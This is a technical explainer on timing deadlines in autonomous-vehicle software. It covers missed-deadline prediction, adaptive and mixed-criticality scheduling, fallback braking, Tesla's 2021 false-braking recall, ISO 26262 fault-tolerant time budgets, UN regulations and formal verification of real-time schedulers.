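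| Required probability of being on time | Average warning compared with a check at the end |
|---|---|
| 100% (worst-case planning) | 301.8 ms |
| 99% | 229.0 ms |
| 95% | 198.0 ms |
| 90% | 183.4 ms |

At 30 m/s, a vehicle travels 5.9 m in 198 ms. Worst-case planning gives the longest warning but raises many false alarms, each of which could stop the vehicle unnecessarily. At the 95% level, over 80% of predictions were correct at every load tested. The method caught almost every deadline miss at the 99% level but overlooked up to 5% of them at the 90% level.

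False alarms would be a bigger problem in a vehicle that rarely misses deadlines. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is late, and the method catches every late plan but also raises an alarm for 1% of the others. At ten plans a second, the vehicle would miss a deadline about every 17 minutes and get a false alarm about every 10 seconds. It couldn't make an emergency stop at every alarm, so it would first have to respond with something milder, such as slowing down or switching to a faster network.

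The calculation also treats the jobs' execution times as independent, so it may underestimate the chance of a miss on a crowded street. The right threshold depends on the road too, since an unnecessary stop does little harm in a car park but can cause a rear-end collision on a motorway.

Engineers can also monitor the progress of a single job as it runs. In *Deadline-Guarded Edge Inference with FPGA Preemption*, Chen, Chen and colleagues track a neural network's progress on a GPU and predict a missed deadline before the network finishes.

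### Doing less work when time is short

When a vehicle's software predicts a missed deadline, it can reduce its workload. The simplest way is to drop frames, as long as the camera still delivers images at a safe rate. The software can also run tasks less often or use faster, less accurate versions of them.

Bai and colleagues combine lower task rates with faster calculations. An inner control loop adjusts how often tasks run to keep each processor's utilisation below a schedulable limit. This adjustment stops working at higher speeds because steering has to run more often. In their example, the steering period falls from 40 to 20 ms as the car speeds up. A 23.5 ms calculation uses 59% of a processor at the longer period but doesn't fit in the shorter one. An outer loop then shortens the calculation, which makes the steering less precise.

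On one-sixteenth-scale model cars, Bai and colleagues' method reduced the share of missed deadlines by 35.4% compared with adjusting task rates alone, and shortened execution times by 24.3%. The largest steering error fell by 12 cm, equivalent to 1.92 m on a full-size car. However, the method's outer loop acted only once every ten seconds. A car at 30 m/s travels 300 m in that time, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can handle a sudden overload. Bai and colleagues expect much shorter intervals on real vehicle hardware.

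Changing the order of tasks can make a vehicle react sooner without reducing the work. In *HCPerf*, Ma, Li and colleagues give an example in which the vehicle needs three one-second tasks for each command. Earliest-deadline-first scheduling produces three commands after 7, 8 and 9 seconds. Finishing all the tasks for one command before starting the next produces them after 3, 6 and 9 seconds. Every task meets its deadline in both cases, but the vehicle first reacts four seconds earlier in the second.

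HCPerf measures driving error, such as the difference between the vehicle's speed and that of the car ahead. When the error grows, HCPerf gives control tasks higher priority so that they issue commands sooner. When the error is small, it gives more priority to meeting deadlines. It also runs sensor tasks less often when the system misses deadlines.

Ma and colleagues first simulated a car that scheduled its tasks by fixed priorities while following another car towards a red light. The time for one sensor-fusion step grew with the cube of the number of objects, so as traffic built up at the junction, the car missed more and more deadlines and eventually hit the car in front.

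The HCPerf scheduler improved driving performance by 7.69% to 45.94% in tests. In a simulation, sensor fusion time suddenly rose from 20 ms to 40 ms. The other schedulers kept missing deadlines until the load fell 70 seconds later, while HCPerf stopped missing them once it had adjusted the task rates. Because HCPerf reacted only after the misses began, a vehicle using it still needs a fallback for the first few late commands.

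### Deadlines that change with the scene

A faster detector isn't always safer, because it may detect an obstacle later. *D3* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2022) compares two pedestrian detectors. The slower one could detect a pedestrian 72 m away, the faster one only 40 m away. At 7 m/s, the vehicle needed 7.7 m to stop with the fast detector and 11.1 m with the slow one, so it could stop for a pedestrian who stepped out 10 m ahead only with the fast one. At 17 m/s, the vehicle needed 43.4 m to stop with the fast detector, more than that detector's 40 m range. With the slow detector it would need about 52 m, well within the 72 m range.

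D3 therefore changes the deadline as the vehicle drives:

1. A policy program estimates the stopping distance and sets an end-to-end deadline based on how close other road users will be.
2. It divides this deadline among the software's components.
3. Each component chooses the most accurate version that should finish in time.
4. If a component is late anyway, a handler quickly releases a substitute, such as the previous plan adjusted for the vehicle's new position. Later components can also start with incomplete input.
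5. After several misses, the policy can start a backup mode that brakes or pulls over.

Gog and colleagues tested this over 50 km of deliberately difficult simulated driving, changing only the object detector.

| How the software ran | Collisions |
|---|---|
| At fixed intervals based on worst-case times | 78 |
| As soon as data arrived | 36 |
| With the best fixed deadline | 34 |
| With deadlines that changed with the scene | 25 |

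Collisions fell by 68%, from 78 to 25. Running each component as soon as its data arrived, instead of at slow fixed intervals, accounted for 42 of the 53 avoided collisions. Changing the deadline with the scene resulted in nine fewer collisions than the best fixed deadline, a 26% reduction.

In one scenario, a person stepped out from behind a truck. At 12 m/s, the vehicle avoided the person when it used either changing deadlines or a fixed deadline of 200 ms. With a 125 ms deadline, the detector was not accurate enough to detect the person in time. At 13 m/s, the vehicle hit the person under every deadline setting.

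The software missed 0.6% of its end-to-end deadlines without D3's handlers and none with them. But meeting a deadline may mean sending an adjusted old plan, so engineers also have to record how often the handlers run and how old those plans are.

### Whether adaptation can be verified

Adaptation makes a vehicle's behaviour harder to verify. Five detectors and five planner settings give 25 combinations and 600 possible switches between them. A feedback loop can also make the system alternate between overload and recovery. Bai and colleagues show that their outer loop remains stable if the real effect of a change on processor use is less than twice the estimate. However, stability doesn't prove that every deadline is met during the adjustment.

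Gog and colleagues see it as an advantage that D3 doesn't require a lengthy schedulability analysis for every deadline and mode change. That makes D3 easier to develop, but it also removes evidence needed for a deadline guarantee. They partly address this by giving the policy program its own fixed deadline and starting the backup mode if the program is late. Engineers could then focus their proof on the monitor and the backup, and treat adaptation as a way to reduce how often the backup is needed. This works only if the backup gets enough processor time even when everything else is overloaded.

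### Protecting the most important tasks

*Mixed-criticality scheduling* reserves that time by dropping less important work in an emergency. Each important task has two execution-time bounds: one that it almost always meets, and a much more cautious one. Suppose one core runs these tasks, with priority in the order listed:

| Task | Importance | Execution time | Period and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
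| Control | High | 2 ms | 10 ms |
| Passenger display | Low | 4 ms | 20 ms |
| Obstacle check | High | 15 ms normally, 30 ms at most | 50 ms |

In normal mode, all three tasks meet their deadlines, and the obstacle check finishes within 29 ms. If the check needs the full 30 ms of processor time and the display keeps running, it finishes at 54 ms and misses its deadline.

With two modes, the scheduler waits until the obstacle check has used up its normal 15 ms, which in the worst case happens 29 ms after the check's release. The scheduler then starts no new display jobs, and the obstacle check finishes at 48 ms. The scheduler returns to normal mode when the core next becomes idle.

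Simply giving the obstacle check higher priority than the display would work less well, because the display could then take 25 ms and miss its 20 ms deadline even in normal mode.

Ma and colleagues describe a related method, EDF-VD, which gives important tasks artificially early deadlines so that they finish sooner on normal runs, leaving time in case they overrun. *Probabilistic Schedulability for MC DAG Tasks* (2026) applies probabilistic timing analysis to mixed-criticality task graphs.

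A passenger display is easy to drop, but most of a driving computer's load comes from perception, which the vehicle can't do without for long. Engineers could drop a comfort feature or a second planner, but they have to show that the vehicle can still stop safely with what remains. The cautious bound on execution time also has to be correct, because if the obstacle check takes 35 ms, it misses its deadline even in the emergency mode.

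### Braking without the main computer

PerceptIn's shuttles have a fallback that doesn't depend on detecting a missed deadline. Radar and, where available, sonar measure the distance to the nearest object in the shuttle's path. Their signals go directly to the vehicle's control unit, which overrides the main computer's commands if the object is too close. According to Yu and colleagues, this path takes as little as 30 ms, compared with at least 149 ms through the main computer. The shuttle can therefore stop for an object as close as 4.1 m, instead of 5 m.

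The radar path helps when the main computer is late or its cameras fail to detect an object. The main computer controls the shuttles more than 90% of the time, which Yu and colleagues consider sufficient for their use.

This approach is harder to use on a motorway. A vehicle at 30 m/s with the same brakes would need to react to objects about 113 m away, far beyond the range of sonar. At that distance, a simple radar rule could wrongly trigger braking for a sign or a car in another lane.

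Autoware duplicates part of its software for a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which Yano and Azumi describe as an emergency stop using dead reckoning (estimating the vehicle's position from its own motion). The duplicated software includes one of the localisation programs and parts of planning and control. One set runs on the main computer and another on a separate control unit.

The set on the main computer can take over if a single program fails, but it may also be late if the whole computer is overloaded. The separate unit avoids that problem if it already has a recent position and a path to follow. Yano and Azumi argue that the manoeuvre must have the highest criticality because the vehicle needs it when normal functions are failing.

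Dead reckoning doesn't detect obstacles, and its errors grow as the vehicle moves. A half-degree error in the estimated heading puts the vehicle about 1 m to the side of its intended path after a 112.5 m stop. Stopping in lane may also be dangerous if traffic is close behind. Engineers therefore have to show that detecting the missed deadline, switching to the fallback and stopping all fit within the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the time before a hazard can occur.

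### Tesla's false braking in October 2021

Badly timed data can also make a safety function act when it shouldn't. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes a case that affected 11,728 vehicles.

On 23 October 2021, Tesla sent an update to drivers testing its Full Self-Driving software. The update introduced a fault that could disrupt communication between the driving computer's two chips when one woke from a low-power state. The fault made neural networks on that chip run "less consistently than expected". The networks could report negative velocities for other vehicles, which triggered false collision warnings and automatic emergency braking.

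Irregular execution was therefore part of the cause, though the communication fault triggered it. Tesla doesn't say how late the networks were, whether they missed a defined deadline, or how the negative velocities arose.

Using the wrong time interval could make emergency braking seem necessary when it isn't. Suppose a Tesla at 30 m/s follows a car at 20 m/s, so the gap closes by 1.33 m in 133 ms. If the software assumes that only 33 ms have passed, it calculates a closing speed of 40 m/s, as if the car ahead were driving backwards at 10 m/s.

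Drivers began reporting false braking the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for vehicles that hadn't installed it. On affected vehicles, it either turned off collision warnings and emergency braking or restored earlier software. Its engineers had reproduced the fault by that evening, and on 25 October Tesla began sending out a corrected version. Tesla received 39 customer reports that were or might be related, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

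The emergency braking relied on the same networks whose timing had gone wrong, so it couldn't protect against the fault. Checking the age and spacing of the networks' results might have caught the problem before the brakes acted. But the vehicle would also have needed a safe response to a failed check, since ignoring the networks would have meant losing their warnings of real obstacles.

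## Timing evidence in safety standards and safety cases

Tesla learned of its timing fault from drivers. A manufacturer seeking approval for a driverless vehicle has to argue beforehand that such faults will not cause harm. It usually does this in a *safety case*, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that an independent assessor can examine. Each premise of a deadline guarantee can be one of these claims.

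| Premise | Evidence an assessor could accept |
|---|---|
| The deadline is short enough for safety | A calculation from speed, braking and detection range, checked by driving tests |
| No task exceeds its bound | Static analysis, or measurements at full load with limits written into the program |
| Every task and chain finishes in time | A response-time and chain analysis that uses the vehicle's real settings |
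| Hardware and system software behave as assumed | A list of the assumptions, with tests or certificates for each |
| The vehicle handles an overrun in time | A time budget from fault to safe state, and tests with deliberate faults |

### ISO 26262 and its integrity levels

ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for functional safety, which means avoiding unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electronics and software. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) explains how engineers identify hazardous events and rate each one by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and whether the people involved could control the outcome. The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. Events with too little risk for an ASIL are labeled QM, for ordinary quality management.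 Every event with an ASIL needs at least one safety goal, which engineers turn into requirements for hardware and software.

Suppose a driverless vehicle fails to brake for a stationary lorry on a motorway. The crash could kill people, motorway driving is common, and there is no driver to step in. The event therefore gets the top rating on all three scales, which makes it ASIL D. A rating one step lower on any one scale would make it ASIL C.

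An ASIL mainly determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check the system. It sets numerical targets only for random hardware failures, and at ASIL D the target is below 10⁻⁸ an hour. Overruns usually come from the design, so this target does not apply to them. The perception task that had a 10⁻⁹ chance of an overrun per job would overrun 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, 3,600 times the hardware target. The standard sets no numerical limit on overruns, so engineers have to show what each overrun leads to.

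### From a hazard to a task period

The *fault-tolerant time interval* (FTTI) is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. It has to cover two parts:

- **Fault detection time** runs from the fault until the vehicle detects it.
- **Fault reaction time** runs from detection until the vehicle reaches a safe state or a temporary fallback mode, which the standard calls emergency operation.

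*A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 requires engineers to divide up the FTTI but gives very little guidance on how. For trucks, *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2021) starts from simple equations of motion, and the same approach works for the running example. The distances and fallback times below are invented.

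A stationary lorry comes into view 133.5 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 112.5 m, which leaves 21 m, or 700 ms. The system in the running example takes up to about 200 ms to produce a plan that accounts for the lorry. If the planner hangs just before it finishes that plan, the FTTI is the 500 ms that remain until the last moment at which full braking can prevent the collision.

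| Part of the budget | Time |
|---|---|
| FTTI | 500 ms |
| Safety margin | 50 ms |
| Switching to the fallback | 100 ms |
| First braking command from the fallback | 30 ms |
| Network and brakes | 20 ms |
| Left for detection | 300 ms |

A monitor checks every 10 ms whether planning has missed a deadline. In the worst case, the planner finishes one job very early and then hangs, so the first missed deadline comes almost two periods later. If the monitor waits for m missed deadlines in a row before it raises the alarm, detection takes up to

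(m + 1) × T + 10 ms

where T is the planning period. With a period of 100 ms, an alarm at the first miss takes at most 210 ms and fits the budget. Waiting for a second miss, to avoid false alarms, takes up to 310 ms and does not. Engineers who want the second miss have to shorten the planning period to 96 ms, which gives 298 ms. (The budget is slightly pessimistic, because a hang just before a plan is ready leaves the least time but is also quick to detect.)

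The stop takes 7.5 s, so the vehicle cannot come to rest within the FTTI, but it only has to reach emergency operation in that time. The emergency operation tolerant time interval limits how long it may stay in that mode. In this example, the fallback has to meet its own deadlines throughout the stop, which means 750 consecutive deadlines if it issues a command every 10 ms.

The budget depends on when the hazardous event begins. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, report that engineers can record the time of a fault exactly but judge the start of the hazard subjectively. If the engineers here had chosen the moment of impact as the start of the hazard, the FTTI would have been 4.25 s. A fallback that began braking after 2 s would then appear well within the limit, but the vehicle would hit the lorry at 19 m/s.

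Jones and colleagues propose calculating a hazard score from 0 to 100, based on distance, relative speed, acceleration and road conditions. Engineers inject a fault into a test or simulation and measure the time until the score passes a threshold. This makes the measurement repeatable, but people still have to choose the threshold for each kind of hazard.

### Functions that share a chip

If vehicle control shares a chip with a passenger display, a fault in the display must not make control fail. The standard's term for this is *freedom from interference*. An annex to its software part groups the possible faults under three headings, shown here with examples from a driving computer.

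| Kind of interference | Example | Common protection |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and execution | A display program loops forever and control never runs | Priorities, time budgets and watchdogs |
| Memory | The display overwrites part of a trajectory | Hardware that blocks access to other programs' memory |
| Exchange of information | Control receives an old trajectory and treats it as new | Sequence numbers, timestamps and checksums |

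These protections miss some timing faults. Hardware that stops one program from writing to another's memory does not stop it from slowing the other's memory accesses. Three cores made a test program on a fourth take 88 times as long without needing to touch its data. Similarly, if a queue delivers every trajectory intact and in order but 300 ms late, sequence numbers and checksums do not detect the delay. To detect it, the receiver has to compare timestamps from synchronized clocks.

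If engineers cannot show freedom from interference, they have to develop all the software involved to the highest ASIL that any of it requires. A display that shares a computer with an ASIL D control program would then have to meet ASIL D as well, which is rarely affordable. Separate computers avoid the problem but use more power, add weight and leave hardware idle. Yano and Azumi therefore want functions of different importance to share hardware, but they say that proving isolation between them on ordinary ROS 2 and Linux is an open problem.

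### Splitting a requirement between two channels

Developing a neural network to ASIL D is very difficult. *ASIL decomposition* can avoid this by giving redundant requirements to two elements that can each achieve the same safety goal. Engineers can divide an ASIL D requirement into C and A, B and B, or D and QM. In the last case, a complex driving channel could be QM while a simple checker meets the full ASIL D requirement.

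Such a checker might accept a trajectory only if the data behind it is less than 300 ms old and the vehicle can stop within the clear distance that a radar measures. Otherwise it brakes. It also needs a deadline for the next trajectory, because a driving channel that hangs sends nothing to check. Because the checker is so small, it is much easier to analyse than the network.

The split is valid only if the two elements have what ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) calls "sufficient independence". A failure of one must not cause the other to fail, and no single cause may disable both. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* describes dependent failure analysis, in which engineers look for single events that would break this independence.

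A fault in a shared clock can affect both a planner and the checker that monitors its timing. If the clock freezes for 200 ms, a trajectory based on data 400 ms old appears to be based on data 200 ms old, and the checker accepts it. Shared memory, power supplies and camera drivers raise similar problems. Saito and colleagues' learned planner runs on the same driving computer as the staged planner that checks it, so a safety case that relied on their independence would have to rule out these shared faults. PerceptIn's radar path is more independent because it has its own sensors and bypasses the main computer.

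Duplicating the processor does not help with deadline overruns. In a lockstep design, two CPU cores run the same program and a circuit compares their outputs at every clock cycle, which detects a hardware fault in one core. But when a crowded street slows the program, both cores are late by the same amount and their outputs still match.

Decomposition also leaves the targets for random hardware failures unchanged, and independent reviews still have to meet the level of the original safety goal.

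### Late results without a fault

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and leaves out nominal performance, which is how well a system works when nothing is broken. If a detector has no defect but takes too long at a busy crossing, the danger may therefore fall outside the standard. Other standards cover this gap:

- **ISO 21448** deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. The busy crossing is what this standard calls a triggering condition. Engineers could respond by limiting the number of objects, lowering the vehicle's speed or excluding such places from its permitted area.
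- **ISO/PAS 8800** extends both kinds of analysis to AI components. An engineer can use it to treat latency on the vehicle's own hardware as a safety requirement for a network, alongside accuracy.
- **ISO/TS 5083** covers the design and testing of the whole automated driving system. The reaction time of the complete vehicle and the move to a minimal-risk manoeuvre belong at this level.
- **UL 4600** sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product has to address. It has no pass mark for driving performance, so a manufacturer has to justify its own limit on stale data.

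When a result is late, engineers following ISO 26262 look for the fault and for a mechanism that handles it. Under ISO 21448, they look for scenes that make a system with no fault late, which testing more copies of the same computer would not reveal.

### Rules that set a time and rules that ask for an argument

UN Regulation 157, published by UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, contains actual time figures. It covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is longer than

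v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. This is the braking model from earlier, divided by speed and with a deceleration of 6 m/s². For a speed difference of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m.

The regulation measures this time from the moment the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 m past the lane marking. That vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 s before then. An automated vehicle that detects the movement at once therefore has 1.07 s to reach full braking, but one that responds only when the wheel reaches the 0.3 m point has 0.35 s.

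Brakes take time to build up force. One of the regulation's reference models increases deceleration by 12.65 m/s² each second, so reaching 6 m/s² takes 0.47 s. This adds about as much distance as a 0.24 s delay. A vehicle with such brakes that waited for the wheel to cross would have only about 0.11 s for sensing, computing and communication. Saito and colleagues' average of 296 ms from shutter to plan would be too slow, but the same computer could comply if it recognised the cut-in earlier.

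The same model assumes a reaction time of 0.75 s, which helps determine which collisions count as preventable. This figure is not a limit on the software, and a vehicle could in some cases react more slowly if it began to brake earlier.

Regulation 157 also requires the manufacturer to document a safety concept for conditions with and without faults, and to state signal priorities on shared data paths wherever priority could affect performance or safety. The approval authority reviews the documents and carries out spot checks and tests.

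Newer UN rules rely much more on arguments. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving and a draft Regulation 185. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers need audited safety management and continuous monitoring after deployment, and the vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft global regulation. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the Amendments* (2026) describe both texts as relying more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria.

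Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent and careful human driver as a general concept and lets manufacturers explain how they apply it, so even the comparison with a human driver does not set a specific reaction time.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, after which the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them have objected.

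| Rules | Time figure | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | 0.35 s in the cut-in formula, 0.75 s in a reference model | That the vehicle avoids defined collisions, with a documented safety concept |
| UN global regulation and draft Regulation 185 | No general reaction time | A safety case, audited safety management and monitoring |
| US federal rules, March 2026 | None specific to automated driving | That the vehicle meets the existing standards, by self-certification |

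Sidley reported in March 2026 that the US had no federal regulation for automated driving systems, although a bill before Congress would expand the road-safety regulator's powers. US law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, so the UN's safety-case approach would fit poorly into one. Sidley considered it almost certain that the US would not copy the UN text.

A rule that sets a time limit is easier to test, but a vehicle might meet the limit on an empty track and miss it on a crowded street. A safety case can cover crowded streets, provided the assessor asks where each deadline came from. Saito and colleagues' 350 ms production target would need further work to justify it.

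### What each kind of evidence leaves unproved

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Timing analysis | All deadlines hold for every pattern of jobs the model allows | That the model and its execution-time bounds match the vehicle |
| Measurement | How long real runs took on real hardware | How long a run takes in conditions nobody tested |
| Fault injection | The monitor and fallback handled the chosen faults in time | The response to other faults, or to the same faults at other moments |
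| Road data | How often results were late in real traffic | The rate of very rare events, and behaviour after the next update |
| Machine-checked proof | A conclusion follows from stated assumptions without a gap | That the assumptions hold in the vehicle |

Fault injection is the most direct test of the FTTI budget. If engineers hang the planner at 300 random moments and the fallback always takes over in time, they can be 95% confident that the fallback would be late after fewer than 1% of such hangs. This result applies only to hangs of that kind in similar scenes.

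Road data cannot confirm that dangerous lateness is very rare. To show with 95% confidence that it occurs less than once in 10⁸ hours, a fleet would need to drive about 3 × 10⁸ hours without a single case. A thousand vehicles driving ten hours a day would take about 82 years, and each software update could change the rate.

Machine-checked proofs address a different weakness, errors in published scheduling theory. Examples include the flawed condition for self-suspending tasks and the ROS 2 analyses that overlooked starvation. Prosa is a library of scheduling theory written for Rocq (formerly Coq), a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof.

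*PROVE-RT* (2026) emphasises that Prosa's theorems depend on explicit assumptions, for example about tasks and scheduling policies, so an assessor can ask for evidence of each one. According to *ProsaBuddy* (2026), the POET tool uses Prosa to produce certificates for response-time analyses. Rocq can check these certificates, so an assessor need not trust POET itself. In the running example, such a certificate could confirm that planning responds within 64 ms if camera jobs take at most 10 ms. If three camera jobs in a row took 17 ms each, planning would be late even though the certificate was correct, because its assumption about camera jobs would not hold.

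A correct theorem may also not hold in a vehicle because programmers implemented the scheduler incorrectly. One remedy is to build a new operating system kernel together with a proof that it is correct. *A Comparative Formal Verification Framework for General-Purpose CPU Scheduling in Rocq* (2026) lists RT-CertiKOS, a verified kernel with fixed-priority real-time scheduling, as an example. Other researchers have connected Prosa to proofs about schedulers written in C, but only for schedulers without interrupts.

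Kuhse, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Deductive Verification for Earliest Deadline First Scheduler Implementations*, worked on existing code instead. They checked the earliest-deadline-first (EDF) schedulers in two versions of RTEMS, an open-source real-time operating system, and one that they added to another, FreeRTOS. They proved that:

1. each job's priority matches its deadline
2. the queue of ready jobs stays correct, with the earliest deadline first
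3. the scheduler picks that job and requests a switch to it if the running job allows preemption.

The work exposed a bug in the obvious way of adding EDF to FreeRTOS. If a job runs past its task's next release time, FreeRTOS leaves the task in the ready queue, and the modified code gave it a new deadline without moving it. Suppose a camera job due at 33 ms overruns while another task's job is due at 50 ms. The camera task's new deadline is 66 ms, but it stays at the front of the queue, so the job due at 50 ms waits behind it. Tests in which every job finished on time would not reveal the bug. Kuhse and colleagues fixed it by reinserting the task into the queue according to its new deadline.

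These scheduler proofs cover one processor core and do not cover the GPU, where most perception runs. They assume that other parts of the kernel work correctly and that the switch to the chosen job happens immediately. They also leave out execution times, which the scheduler does not need, so a driving computer could run a verified scheduler and still miss every deadline because its tasks take too long.

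### What a certificate covers

Suppliers often certify a chip or an operating system before they know which vehicle will use it. ISO's vocabulary defines *ASIL capability* as the ability to meet assumed safety requirements at a given ASIL. The vehicle manufacturer still has to show that the assumed requirements match the real vehicle and that its engineers follow the supplier's conditions of use.

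Texas Instruments' documentation for its TMS320F280015x microcontrollers, for example, describes checks that should detect a fault in the chip and bring it to a safe state within the FTTI. The FTTI depends on the vehicle, so how often the checks must run depends on where the chip is used. The budget above allows 300 ms for detection, so a self-test that ran every 500 ms would be too slow, even if it was frequent enough in another product.

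These are small control chips, which could run a brake controller but not a perception network. The same reasoning applies to larger platforms, where an operating system's certificate can support the claim that its scheduler and memory protection work as specified. The certificate does not establish how long a customer's neural network takes to run, whether the customer's tasks fit on the processor, or how much a GPU slows those tasks by competing for shared memory.

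An ASIL D rating does not by itself establish that a particular braking command will arrive in time, so an assessor has to read the certificate's scope, including the exact version, the permitted settings and the supplier's assumptions.

### Whether bounded execution times suit neural networks

Yano and Azumi consider absolute timing guarantees impractical on driving hardware, so they rely on how the vehicle responds to a missed deadline. They want one analysis that covers detecting an imminent miss, switching to a fallback and scheduling the fallback afterwards. Existing work treats these stages separately.

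There is a good case for bounding execution time. ISO 26262's software part calls for an upper estimate, which is less demanding than a mathematical proof. Much of the variation in execution time comes from things engineers can limit, such as the number of objects or other programs' use of memory, and Balszun and colleagues argued for writing such limits into the program. Without a bound, engineers need to know how often overruns happen, which is hard to establish because slow jobs come in groups and tests miss rare scenes.

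The two sides disagree less about the fallback. Yano and Azumi want its execution guaranteed at the highest criticality, which requires a bound on its running time. Small programs such as a controller, a checker or an emergency stop can meet this requirement on reserved hardware. For perception on a shared GPU, Yano and Azumi currently have the stronger case. PerceptIn's slowest run took over four times as long as its average, and a proven bound would have to be even longer.

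Even with a good fallback, the network's timing matters, because stopping on a motorway is itself a risk. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is late, at ten plans a second, and the vehicle stops after two late plans in a row. It would stop about once every 116 days of driving if late plans were independent, but about every 33 minutes if half of all late plans were followed by another because the street was still crowded. The manufacturer would then have to defend both the stops and the missed deadlines in its safety case.
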